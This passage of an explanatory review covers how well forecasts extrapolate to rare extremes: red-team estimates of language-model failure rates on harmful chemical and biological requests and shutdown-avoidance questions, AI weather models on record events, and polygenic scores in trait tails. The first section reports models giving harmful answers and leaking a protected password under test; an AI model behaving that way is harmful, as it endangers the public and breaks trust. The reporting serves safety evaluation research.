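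For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a failure probability of about 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 about 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If the straight line continues, it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, so the riskiest of 10,000 prompts should fail about 0.2% of the time and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%.

To test this, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all asking how to make it. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest failure probability among up to 90,000 prompts and the chance of at least one failure among up to 500,000. They mostly scored each prompt by the probability that a Claude model would produce one specific harmful answer or a keyword from it. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution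 to all the scores, which amounts to extrapolating from the bulk of the data. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten scores | Normal distribution fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest failure probability of any prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set failure probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

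An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. For the highest failure probability, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The line was too low 34% of the time, and the normal distribution was too low 72% of the time. The bottom row matters because prompts that almost never work can still produce a failure when there are many of them. If 100,000 prompts each have a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, at least one failure is practically certain.

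The errors were smaller in a more realistic test, where the researchers sampled at least 100 full answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a keyword. The average error for the riskiest prompt was 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether its failure probability would exceed one half. In another test, the model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown under 100,000 different sets of background instructions. The line's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the normal distribution. When no test case had reached one half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the average errors were 0.14 for the line and 0.18 for the normal distribution.

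Measuring small probabilities by sampling answers takes a lot of computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once and set to always choose the most likely next word, but gave at least one to 74% over the 10,000 samples. The researchers cut the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20 by altering each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then reweighting the results to estimate the original model's probabilities. They report that extreme value theory, applied to these estimates, accurately predicts both average and worst-case harm on new requests. They also found that harmless-looking rewording could change a request's failure probability by several orders of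 magnitude, so testing one wording may be a poor guide to how often another fails.

### Failures of a kind the test never sampled

Jones and colleagues assumed that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and acknowledged that real attackers adapt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can fail even when the assumption holds. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million belongs to a kind that usually makes the model misbehave. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing none, while ten billion prompts from users would contain about a hundred. The highest test scores would then come only from the common kinds of prompt, and no method of extrapolating from them could reveal the rare kind.

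They separate this from two other sources of error. One is chance variation in the top test scores, which tends to make the forecast too high when the line uses ten scores and the standard estimates of how rare each score is. This fits the finding that the forecasts of Jones and colleagues were too low only 34% of the time. The other is curvature, which makes the forecast too high if the tail is lighter than exponential and too low if it is heavier. In contrast, a missing kind of dangerous prompt always lowers the forecast.

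Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven language models on prompts that real users had sent to chatbots and that a filter had marked as toxic. They counted a response as a failure if it began with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they randomly split 2,300 of these prompts into 250 for testing and 2,050 to represent later use. The forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude. Because the split was random, a change in how people used the model can't explain the error. The models had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, and larger models did no better or worse.

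Schwarzer and Niekum reduce forecast error by changing the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and fine-tune the model so that forecasts from the test set are more accurate for the deployment set. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this divided the squared error on new passwords by about 60. Training the model only to leak less, or correcting the forecast afterwards, divided it by less than 6. On the toxic prompts, gentler fine-tuning, which barely changed the model, divided the error by 3.2.

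Training for predictability alone can be dangerous, because a model can also become predictable by failing more often. Without a safeguard against this, training reduced the squared error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest probability of leaking the password from about 0.11 to over 0.5. With the safeguard, that probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. But the training requires a large sample that already includes the rare kinds of prompt, and the tests covered only new examples of the kinds used in training.

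## Can AI weather models forecast conditions beyond the record?

Weather forecasting is the best-measured test of how learned models perform beyond their training data, because forecasts can be checked every day and compared with those of physics-based models. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the equations of air motion to calculate how it will change. Those equations still apply when conditions exceed the historical record. An AI weather model instead learns from past weather how the atmosphere usually changes over a short step, often six hours, and repeats that step to forecast days ahead. Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

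The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces ERA5 and also runs the leading physics-based forecasts. These include HRES, a single high-resolution run, and an ensemble of 50 runs that start from slightly different conditions. AI models now beat both on most overall measures. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI model GraphCast outperformed HRES on 90% of 1,380 measures, and that GenCast, an AI ensemble, outperformed ECMWF's ensemble on 97% of 1,320. Researchers disagree about whether this lead extends to unprecedented weather.

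### A model trained without strong cyclones

The most direct evidence against AI models comes from an experiment on tropical cyclones. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained the AI model FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015, but left out the times when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure, so this removed a quarter of the training data, including nearly all Category 3 to 5 storms. For comparison, they trained one version on all the data and another on data that lacked a random quarter but kept the strong storms. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals in the ERA5 reanalysis.

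The versions trained with strong storms forecast these 20 fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their intensity. In forecasts from the version trained without strong storms, pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, this version predicted the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it predicted a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, and nothing in the output indicated that the forecast was unreliable. Ordinary checks would not have revealed the problem either, because this version was about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strong storms.

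Sun and colleagues also removed strong storms from the training data one ocean at a time. The version trained without strong western Pacific storms still predicted that Pacific storms would intensify, and for 3 of 13 it did about as well as the version trained on all the data. So FourCastNet could apply what it had learned from strong storms in one ocean to another. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure had remained in the training data, but they did not help. Those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapour, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two types of storm.

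Adding physical constraints might not fix this failure. Wind and pressure in real cyclones are in a certain balance, which every version of FourCastNet violated near the storm's centre. The fully trained version violated it about as badly as the version that failed.

### The records of 2018 and 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested existing models on a much larger set of events. They counted an ERA5 value as a record if it was more extreme than any at that location in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. Over land in 2020, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave can produce many records.

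Over all cases, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and both they and a third AI model, Pangu-Weather, forecast wind better. For record-breaking events, HRES had smaller errors than all three at nearly every lead time, with the largest gap in the first few days. The AI models predicted too few records, and they underestimated heat records by an amount that grew almost linearly with the margin over the old record. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern for 2018 and inferred that AI forecasts have an implicit cap near the most extreme value in their training data. Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, said in a 2026 press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

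Published results are mostly consistent with this. Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed comparisons of AI and physics-based forecasts of extremes. Only a handful dealt with record-breaking events, and in these the physics-based models generally did better. But almost all of them tested AI models that produce a single number for each place and time. The review also left out preprints, and several replies to Zhang and colleagues appeared as preprints in October 2026.

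### Why an average looks too cautious

The replies start from the fact that developers usually train such models to minimize squared error, and the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a town's record is 40 degrees and, given everything a forecaster can know, tomorrow's temperature follows a normal distribution with an average of 38 degrees and a standard deviation of 2. The best single forecast is then 38. About 16% of such days break the record, but this forecast never predicts that one will. It is too low by about 3 degrees on average on record-breaking days, and by about 4.7 degrees on days that beat the record by at least 2 degrees.

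A perfect forecast of the average would therefore predict too few records and make its largest errors on the largest records. Zhang and colleagues found both patterns, but neither shows that a model can't extrapolate. A forecast of the full distribution would have given a 16% chance of a record.

However, averaging doesn't account for all of HRES's advantage. HRES is a single run, so it describes one possible future. If it were a random draw from the distribution above, it would predict the right number of records, but often on the wrong days. On days when the record was broken, its forecasts would average 38, so its errors would be at least as large as those of the average forecast, but they were smaller. For heat records in 2022, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* reports that HRES was above the average of ECMWF's ensemble more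 than 80% of the time, whereas a random draw would be above the true average about half the time. HRES may have benefited from its finer grid or from being judged against data that the same model helped produce, and the ensemble's forecasts may have been too cool.

A forecast that understates an extreme can still be informative. If a model predicts 38 when a record is likely and 35 when it is not, users can learn to treat 38 as a warning. Biegert and colleagues tested for this by converting each model's single-number forecasts into distributions, using the outcomes that had followed lower and higher forecasts. They found that, after this conversion, GraphCast and FuXi forecast extremes better than HRES in most settings, even at record thresholds. They fitted the conversion to the same 2020 data they used for the test, so the gain in practice could be smaller.

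*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) concludes that AI and physics-based models contain similar amounts of information and differ mainly in calibration. HRES, a physics-based model, predicts records much more often than the AI models do, so it usually scores better when a test includes only cases where an extreme occurred. The AI models generally score better when the test penalizes false alarms more than misses.

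### AI ensembles and record heat

Newer AI models avoid the problem by producing many possible futures, as a physics-based ensemble does. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* compares two of them, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with ECMWF's ensemble over all land in 2022. The comparison also includes a version of that ensemble that the researchers corrected statistically, as weather services often do. The table shows the results for heat records, with the first two columns covering forecasts three days ahead and the last covering lead times from 12 hours to five days.

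| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score over ECMWF's ensemble | Records observed for each one forecast | Records hotter than every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's ensemble | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| ECMWF's ensemble, corrected | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| GenCast, operational | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

Records occurred about one and a half times as often as the probabilities from ECMWF's ensemble implied. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded all 50 of its runs, even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier. The corrected version missed few records entirely, partly because it predicted them too often. WeatherNext 2 got the frequency nearly right, and both AI models passed the check on severity. These results cover only temperature in one year. Temperature varies smoothly enough to provide large samples, but similar tests are harder for cyclones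 and extreme rain.

Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's on a coarser grid, moving the threshold further past the record in steps of local year-to-year variability. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles improved on ECMWF's threshold-weighted score for heat by 18% to 34% at the record and by 55% to 62% two steps beyond it. Ten days ahead, the improvement was 2% to 10% at the record and 26% to 46% two steps beyond it. The AI ensembles generally scored better for cold too, though for most of them the advantage shrank as the threshold moved further past the record.

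The results for wind were weaker. Two days ahead, three of the four AI ensembles beat ECMWF's by 16% to 19% at the record. Ten days ahead, at the most extreme threshold, two of these three were about 5% worse than ECMWF's, and only ArchesWeatherGen was still better. The fourth, a small version of GenCast, did worse on wind records throughout.

WeatherNext 2's growing lead on heat is weak evidence that it can predict extreme heat. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that about 99% of its two-day improvement at the record came from cases where no record occurred and ECMWF's ensemble had given one a higher probability than WeatherNext 2 had. Avoiding false alarms is a useful skill, but it differs from predicting the heat when it comes. In the 28 cases where heat reached the highest threshold, WeatherNext 2's errors were 18% larger than those of ECMWF's ensemble, although a comparison restricted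 to such cases favours forecasts that exaggerate the chance of extreme heat. ECMWF's ensemble was easy to beat overall because it had predicted heat this extreme about eight times too often.

This seems to contradict the finding that ECMWF's ensemble predicts too few heat records. The two studies used different grids and levels of extremity, but their data on the actual weather also differed.

### Which dataset counts as the truth?

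No instrument measures the temperature everywhere on Earth, so researchers judge forecasts against a reconstruction. Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly used ERA5, while the other study mainly used the starting conditions of HRES, which come from a newer version of ECMWF's model on a finer grid. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 cases of record heat and the HRES data contain 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The disagreement is especially large in mountains, where the finer grid shows temperature differences that ERA5 smooths out.

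AI models tend to score best against the data they were trained on. WeatherNext 2 and the operational GenCast were both fine-tuned on HRES data, and both clearly beat ECMWF's ensemble when those data were treated as the truth. Against ERA5, their Brier scores for records were worse than the ensemble's three days ahead but better three and a half days ahead, when the forecasts were for daytime in most places. In 2020, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the ensemble against ERA5 but did worst of all against the HRES data.

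The same problem affects the case against AI models. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of judging each model against its own dataset, which was ERA5 for the AI models and the HRES data for HRES. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020, judging all the models against the same dataset. For heat and cold records in ERA5, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES in two-day forecasts when judged against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when they were all judged against the HRES data. For record winds, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models with either dataset. The finding that AI models underestimate record winds therefore has better support than the finding about temperature.

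Weather stations offer a more independent check, though both reconstructions use their readings. Against 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 improved on the Brier score of ECMWF's ensemble for record heat by 10% three days ahead and by 19% three and a half days ahead. The AI lead on heat therefore doesn't depend on using the HRES data, though it is smaller at the stations. All the forecasts also missed more records at the stations. About half of the station heat records were hotter than every run of the AI ensembles, while 62% to 63% were hotter than every run of ECMWF's. This is probably partly because a station measures one spot, while a forecast covers a whole grid cell.

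The results from ArchesWeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 thus counter part of the case against AI models. Zhang's group, which made the original criticism, is now running its own test on probabilistic AI models, according to Physics World.

### Is a local record outside the training range?

A global model can forecast a local record correctly without extrapolating if its training data include similar weather from other places. These studies also define records by calendar month, so a record high for March can be cooler than an ordinary July day in the same town.

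On 16 April 2024, Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain, about as much as it normally gets in a year and a half, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. In ERA5, the average over a square 100 km wide around the city reached 60 mm in 12 hours, compared with a previous maximum of 33 mm since 1979. GraphCast predicted a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead, both well above anything in its training data for the area.

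Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, consider two explanations for GraphCast's forecast of the Dubai storm. GraphCast could have extrapolated from weaker storms around Dubai, or it could have learned from equally strong storms elsewhere, which they call translocation. The training data contained many storms of the same type, with as much rain or more, between 20 and 50 degrees north. The northward flow of moist air was unprecedented around Dubai but had precedents elsewhere in that band. The researchers also traced which inputs affected GraphCast's forecast of rain in Dubai six hours ahead. Nearby conditions mattered most, but inputs from as far away as the eastern Atlantic and the eastern Pacific had some influence.

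This makes translocation plausible but does not prove it. A proof would require retraining GraphCast without the similar storms, which the researchers considered too expensive. Having similar storms in the training data does not guarantee an accurate forecast. FuXi learned from the same reconstruction and predicted the timing of the Dubai storm well, but its five-day forecast stayed below the old maximum of 33 mm. Sun and colleagues also found that GraphCast poorly forecast five of the heaviest storms of this type anywhere in the Northern Hemisphere from 2020 to 2023, each with more than 90 mm in 12 hours. Storms this heavy are rare everywhere, so a model has few examples to learn from.

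Zhang and colleagues treat every local record as a case outside the training range. By that definition, the AI ensembles can forecast beyond the range. If the training range includes similar weather in other places and months, the heat studies don't show how often the models had to forecast outside it.

### What remains of the cyclone result

None of the replies overturns the experiment in which FourCastNet failed on Category 5 storms. The versions that failed and those that succeeded differed in whether their training data contained strong tropical cyclones. Averaging and the choice of dataset can't explain the failure, because all the versions had the same design and training objective, and the researchers judged them all against ERA5. The October studies of heat used models with complete training histories, so they did not test what happens when the training data contains no comparable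 event from anywhere.

The experiment tested only one kind of storm and one early AI model, which issues single-number forecasts. Sun and colleagues expect other AI models to fail in the same way because those models learn similarly, but they acknowledge that models might learn to forecast some kinds of extreme weather from weaker examples.

Newer models have improved mainly at forecasting where cyclones will go. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared three AI ensembles with ECMWF's on 178 tropical cyclones. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave better position forecasts for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score. But FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak winds, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. The better tracks are little evidence of extrapolation, since FourCastNet predicted tracks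 well even without strong storms in its training data. The large-scale winds that steer a cyclone are not rare. Chalumeau and colleagues did not repeat the experiment of withholding strong storms from training.

One recent study did withhold extreme storms and got a more encouraging result, though on a different task. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) built a model that generates possible continuations of a storm over southeast Texas from its first hours. They removed the 96 most extreme cases from training, including Hurricane Harvey, and then generated 32 versions of each. For a typical case, about a third of the versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real storm's duration and its peak intensity. However, the researchers had specified that the model should produce an extreme storm, whereas a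 forecasting model has to predict whether one is coming.

An AI model can also get the frequency of extremes wrong and still identify the conditions that lead to them. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, trained an AI model on 100 years of weather simulated by a simplified physics-based climate model, and had 50,000 more simulated summers to check results against. Summers generated by the AI model had the wrong frequency of heatwaves, even of those expected once a decade. The researchers then used its forecasts only to decide which runs of the physics-based model looked likely to produce a heatwave, copying those and stopping others. With 400 runs at a time, this gave accurate frequencies for heatwaves as rare as once in tens of thousands of years, with as little as a hundredth of the usual computation. Extreme value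 theory, applied to 400 ordinary runs, gave ranges that contained the right answer but were up to four times as wide as those from the AI-guided method.

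## Do polygenic scores hold for people with extreme traits?

Polygenic scores, which predict traits from DNA, can be inaccurate for people with extreme traits even when the data include many such people. Very short people may be short for different reasons from people who are slightly below average height, and the score may not account for those reasons. FourCastNet had a different problem. It failed on Category 5 storms because its training data contained no tropical cyclones of that strength.

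### How a polygenic score is built

At millions of places in human DNA, some people have a different letter from others. To predict height, researchers measure many of these variants in a large group of people. They test each variant separately and estimate how much taller or shorter people are, on average, for each copy they carry. To calculate a person's polygenic score, S, they multiply each variant's estimated effect by the number of copies the person carries (0, 1 or 2) and add up the results. For example, two copies of a variant worth 2 mm and one copy of a variant worth −1 mm add 3 mm to S. The person's actual height is V.

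Most scores use only common variants, typically those with a frequency of at least 1%. The effects of rarer ones are hard to estimate. In a study of 60,000 people, a variant with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 would have about 12 carriers, too few to measure anything but a very large effect.

Common variants leave much of the variation in traits unexplained. A study of 5.4 million people found 12,111 common variants for height that together account for about 40% of its variance, according to *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals* (2026). Height's heritability, the share of the variance due to all genetic differences, is about 80%. For traits in general, *Structural variants contribute substantially to complex trait heritability* (2026) attributes roughly 20% of heritability to rare variants.

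### What score should an extreme person have?

A sum of thousands of small effects is close to normally distributed. If everything else that affects the trait also adds up to a normal distribution, the average score rises in a straight line with the trait. With both measured in standard deviations from the mean,

E[S | V = v] = ρv,

where ρ is the correlation between score and trait. In *Identification and analysis of individuals who deviate from their genetically-predicted phenotype* (2023), a score built from 3,198 variants explained 31.6% of the variance in height, so ρ was 0.56. The tallest 1% of people are on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, and their scores should average 1.5 standard deviations above it. The line therefore already allows for regression to the mean.

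In *Distinct genetic architecture in the tails of complex traits*, Souaiaia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this line on 74 traits, including blood chemistry, body measurements and cognitive tests. They used up to 369,132 people of European ancestry from UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 British volunteers. They estimated the variants' effects in half of the sample and calculated scores for the other half. They then fitted a straight line relating score to trait value and measured how far the average scores of people in the top and bottom 1% of the trait fell from it. They call this the POPout test, and a positive result means that people with extreme traits have scores closer to the average than the line predicts.

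In 68 of the 74 traits, at least one tail departed significantly from the line. Of the 148 tails, 108 did, and in 98 of these the polygenic scores were closer to the average than expected. In the other ten they were further from it, perhaps because some variants strengthen each other's effects or act more strongly in certain environments.

The departures grew towards the extremes. On average, scores were only about 0.01 standard deviations too close to the mean in the outer 10% of the trait distributions, but 0.18 in the outer 0.5% and 0.33 in the outer 0.1%. Fewer results were significant at the last two thresholds because the groups were smaller. The researchers had discarded traits that departed from the line in the middle 80% of the distribution, so checking only people in that range would have shown no problem with any of the 74 traits.

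The size of the effect varied widely between traits. For blood phosphate, scores followed the line in both tails, while for sitting height they departed from it in both. People in the bottom 1% for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, had scores 0.37 standard deviations too close to the mean. For people in the top 1% of red cell distribution width, a measure of how much a person's red blood cells vary in size, scores were 0.50 standard deviations too close. Souaiaia and colleagues picked these four traits as clear illustrations, so the last three overstate the typical effect.

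### The shortest people in Norway and Finland

An earlier study of height found the same pattern in one tail. In *Common Variants Show Predicted Polygenic Effects on Height in the Tails*, Chan, Holmen and colleagues (2011) selected 1,214 people from the tallest and shortest 1% to 1.5% of about 78,000 Norwegians and Finns. They calculated each person's score from 143 variants and used simulations to estimate the expected average scores.

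The tall group matched the prediction at every threshold. The short group's scores were slightly too high (p = 0.006), but the discrepancy was no longer significant when Chan and colleagues removed the shortest 0.25% of the population (p = 0.53). Among that shortest 0.25% alone, it was highly significant (p about one in a million). The model appeared to hold in the 1% tails and fail only further out.

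The less extreme group had about 450 people in each tail, so the study could easily have missed a departure of less than a tenth of a standard deviation there. Souaiaia and colleagues had larger samples and stronger scores, so they could detect departures much closer to the middle.

Chan and colleagues also compared siblings' heights, which requires no genetic data. People between the 0.25th and 1.5th percentiles for height had siblings who averaged 1.05 standard deviations below the mean. The siblings of the shortest 0.25% should have been shorter still, but they averaged only 0.97 standard deviations below. The siblings of the tallest 0.25% averaged 1.29 above. So the siblings of the shortest people often did not share the cause of that extreme shortness.

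In simulations, rare variants could produce this pattern. The data would fit either ten variants, each with a frequency of 0.5% and lowering height by one standard deviation, or a single variant of the same frequency lowering it by two. But Chan and colleagues could not rule out poor nutrition in early life or serious childhood illness as causes.

### Rare variants or something else?

Anything that moves people into the tail regardless of their common variants will pull the average polygenic score there towards the population mean. A rare variant can do this, but so can a disease or a faulty blood test.

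Souaiaia and colleagues tried to limit the other causes. They excluded people with cancer, pregnant women and people on insulin, left out users of cholesterol-lowering drugs from the blood analyses, and adjusted the traits for age, sex, smoking, drinking and other factors. They then repeated the test in three separate groups:

| Group | Traits | Average number of people per trait | Correlation with the original effects |
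|---|---|---|---|
| People measured twice, about five years apart | 50 | 12,007 | 0.69 |
| UK Biobank members of non-European ancestry | 55 | 17,407 | 0.62 |
| Americans of European ancestry | 27 | 53,196 | 0.61 |

Averaging two measurements reduces the influence of a passing infection or a laboratory error, so the first row is evidence against those explanations. But a chronic illness would show up at both visits and in all three groups. The correlations show only that the same tails tended to stand out, and effects half as large could have produced the same correlations.

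For a second test, the researchers used 17,289 pairs of siblings. If a trait depends on many small genetic effects, the sibling of someone v standard deviations from the mean should be ½h²v from it on average, where h² is the heritability. With a heritability of 0.8, a person three standard deviations above the mean should have a sibling 1.2 above it. If the cause is a new mutation, the sibling should be near the average. If it is a rare variant inherited from a parent, about half of the siblings should also be extreme. A test that combines these two signs of rare variants, called STANDout, again showed nothing unusual for phosphate and clear departures from the polygenic pattern for the other three illustrative traits. Across all the traits, its results correlated at 0.60 with those of the POPout test. An illness could also explain why someone is extreme when their sibling is not, and this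 test can't distinguish that from a new mutation.

DNA sequencing provides more direct evidence because it can identify the rare variants. Souaiaia and colleagues added these variants to the scores and ran the POPout test again. Of the 98 tails where scores had been too close to the average, 66 belonged to traits with at least one significant rare variant. The departure shrank in 56 of those 66. The reduction was statistically significant in 11, where it averaged about 50%. Adding the variants removed the whole departure for low cholesterol, 90% for low albumin (a blood protein) and 38% for high red cell distribution width.

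Baya, Lassen and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals who deviate from polygenic expectation are enriched for damaging variants*, looked for rare damaging variants in UK Biobank members whose traits differed greatly from what their polygenic scores predicted. People who were much shorter than predicted more often had variants that disabled *ACAN* or *IGF1*, two genes already linked to growth disorders. People who were much taller than predicted more often had damaging variants in *FBN1*. Patients with type 2 diabetes who carried a harmful rare variant in *HNF1A* or *HNF4A* had lower polygenic scores than other patients, as one would expect if the rare variant accounted for much of their risk.

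Rare variants are therefore a real cause of the departures, but their share is uncertain because most of the 98 tails still lack direct evidence. Souaiaia and colleagues attribute much of the remainder to variants too rare for current studies to detect, which is plausible but hard to test. Age at menopause is a difficult case for this explanation. *Striking Departures from Polygenic Architecture in the Tails of Complex Traits* (2024), an earlier version of the work, reported that women with very early menopause had scores much closer to the average than expected, yet a large search had found no significant rare variants that make menopause earlier. The researchers suggested that selection had left only extremely rare ones. Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system where several of them work, acknowledges in a statement that environment and lifestyle are also major causes of extreme traits.

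### Why rare variants would gather in the tails

Souaiaia and colleagues propose stabilizing selection as the explanation. If people at both extremes of a trait have fewer surviving children, a variant that pushes its carriers far from the average cannot become common, while a variant with a tiny effect is nearly harmless and can spread. Over many generations, this leaves the large effects in rare variants, so a score built from common variants misses the variants that matter most at the extremes.

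They simulated this in a population of 10,000. Without selection, about 1% of individuals in the most extreme percentiles of the trait carried a rare variant large enough to explain their position. With strong stabilizing selection, about 28% did, and the scores in the tails bent towards the average, as they do in real data. The 28% figure does not apply to people, because the simulated trait was entirely genetic and the simulated genome was tiny. The bend was clear when mutations had many tiny effects and a few large ones, but it nearly vanished when the effects followed a normal distribution.

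UK Biobank data on participants' number of children fit this account. For traits where people with higher values had more children, the POPout effect averaged 0.20 in the lower tail and 0.05 in the upper. For traits where people with lower values had more children, it averaged 0.09 in the lower tail and 0.17 in the upper. This evidence is weaker than it might seem from the simulation, because an illness can both push someone into the tail and reduce the number of children they have.

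### What trait do people with extreme scores have?

The POPout test concerns E[S | V], but a doctor with a patient's score needs E[V | S].

People with extreme traits can have less extreme scores than expected even when the score accurately predicts the average trait of people with extreme scores. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.5 with a trait, and everything is normally distributed. The top 1% of people by trait then have scores that average 1.33 standard deviations above the mean. Now suppose one person in 200 carries a rare variant that adds three standard deviations to the trait, whatever their score. Carriers make up about a third of the new top 1%, and the average score in that group drops to 1.0. The POPout test would detect this drop easily. But the variant raises the average trait by the same 0.015 standard deviations at every score, so people with extreme scores still have,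 on average, the trait values the score predicts.

The spread around the prediction changes, because a few people at every score are now much higher than predicted. In forecasting terms, the average is right but the tail is badly calibrated.

The example assumes that rare variants add to the effect of common ones without altering it. *Polygenic backgrounds influence phenotypic consequences of variants in cells, individuals, and populations* (Chapel, Dennis and de Boer, 2026) reports growing evidence that the two add together in disease risk. *Investigating the sources of variable impact of pathogenic variants* (Wei, Border and colleagues, 2025) found that polygenic scores still predicted the trait among carriers of harmful rare variants in four of six conditions. It also found that other genes changed how strongly some rare variants acted. But those carriers made up less than 1% of the sample,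 so this could hardly affect the average trait at a given score.

In one analysis, Souaiaia and colleagues did start from the score. They treated the top 1% of red cell distribution width as a disease and tested how well the score predicted who had it. If the relationship between score and trait had stayed linear in the tail, people in the top 5% of scores would have had 4.1 times the odds of people with middling scores. The observed ratio was 1.8. For the bottom 1% of haemoglobin, the expected ratio was 3.7 and the observed ratio was again 1.8. When they defined the disease as the most extreme quarter of trait values, the scores performed about as well as expected.

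In a simple calculation, an expected odds ratio of 4.1 implies a correlation of about 0.26 between score and trait. If about three-quarters of the people in the top 1% of the trait were there for reasons unrelated to their score, the odds ratio would fall to about 1.8. The average score of the whole top 1% would fall by about 0.5 standard deviations, which matches the POPout result. Someone in the top 5% of scores would then have a 1.7% chance of being in the top 1% of the trait, instead of 3.2%. The unrelated reasons need not be genetic; iron deficiency, for example, also raises red cell distribution width.

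Adding rare variants to polygenic scores improved predictions at the extremes far more than it improved predictions overall. On average, the share of variance that the scores explained rose by a relative 11.6%, while the odds ratios for the extreme 1% rose by 71.7%.

### Trait plotted against score

Breast cancer studies that group women by score provide some of the best evidence that the highest scores can be accurate. In *Prediction of Breast Cancer Risk Based on Profiling With Common Genetic Variants* (2015), women in the top 1% of a 77-variant score had 3.36 times the disease odds of women in the middle fifth, close to what the model predicted. Mavaddat (2019) reports that a later score with 313 variants was also well calibrated in its tails, and that women in the top 1% had a lifetime risk of 32.6%.

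This does not contradict the result for red cell distribution width, because here the score is extreme but the outcome is fairly common. Around one woman in eight or nine develops breast cancer in countries such as Britain and the United States, so having the disease is closer to being in the most extreme quarter of a trait than in the most extreme 1%.

Wei and colleagues divided UK Biobank members into a thousand groups by polygenic score and compared them with carriers of harmful rare variants. For body mass index (BMI), triglycerides and HDL cholesterol, non-carriers with the most extreme scores had average values at least as extreme as the carriers'. This was not true of LDL cholesterol or diabetes. Groups with the highest scores can therefore have very high average trait values, but the comparison does not show whether those averages were as high as the scores predicted.

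*Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* (2025) tested for curvature in the relation between a score for cognitive ability and a range of outcomes, and found none that was significant. Such a test depends mostly on people with ordinary scores, though, and the study's closer look at the extremes compared only the top and bottom tenths.

A polygenic score may predict the average trait correctly but misjudge how widely people vary around it. In *Beyond predictive R2*, Mefford, Smullen and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast different percentiles of a trait rise with the score. For height, the 5th percentile rose by 0.51 standard deviations for each standard deviation of score, and no percentile they tested rose by more than 0.57. For BMI, the 5th percentile rose by 0.18, the average by 0.35 and the 95th percentile by 0.60. Among people whose score is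 two standard deviations above the mean, average BMI is therefore 0.7 standard deviations higher than among people with an average score, but the 95th percentile is 1.2 higher. A prediction that assumed the same spread at every score would understate how many high scorers become severely obese.

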